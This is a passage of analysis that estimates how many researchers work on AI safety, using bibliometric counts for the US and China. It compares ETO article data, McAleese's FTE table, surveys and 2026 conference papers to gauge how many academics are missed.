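*AI safety*, by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation (21% of the world total) and 6,772 with one at a Chinese organisation (12%). Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences come second and third among all organisations, after Carnegie Mellon University. Neither is in McAleese's technical table, where the only Chinese group is Yaodong Yang's at Peking University, with 10 FTEs (less than 2% of the total).

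These articles cover much more than alignment. The definition in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* includes research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects. The American figures imply about 56,000 articles worldwide, roughly 25 times the number of safety papers that Silva and Oduro found at the ten conferences they covered. Many of the 56,000 probably concern the reliability of ordinary systems.

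If China also had 12% of the narrower field and McAleese's other figures were right, it would have about 80 technical FTEs instead of 10. The share could be lower, because ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that Chinese authors are less prominent in safety than in AI research overall. It could also be higher, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract. Chinese output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024 and US output by 66%, so a list of established organisations can quickly go out of date.

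The surveys add little about China. More than 90% of Bo and colleagues' respondents were in North America or Europe, and none of AE Studio's respondents named a Chinese organisation as their employer.

Many university researchers elsewhere are also outside the networks that McAleese searched. In 2026, 804 of the 954 safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety* had no detected link to a known safety organisation or funder. If each paper took half a year of one person's full-time work, these papers would represent about 400 FTEs, two thirds of McAleese's technical total. The figure would be about 200 at three months per paper and about 800 at a full year. These papers come from only two conferences, because the data stop before the year's third. Hilton also found that including wider academic work more than doubled the technical total. Arb Research probably captures more of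 this work than McAleese, because its search includes preprints and conferences.

Most of the 2026 papers come from outside the known organisations, so the missing academics probably work on the topics common at conferences. Including them would add most to the headcounts for interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming, and very little to those for control or agent foundations.
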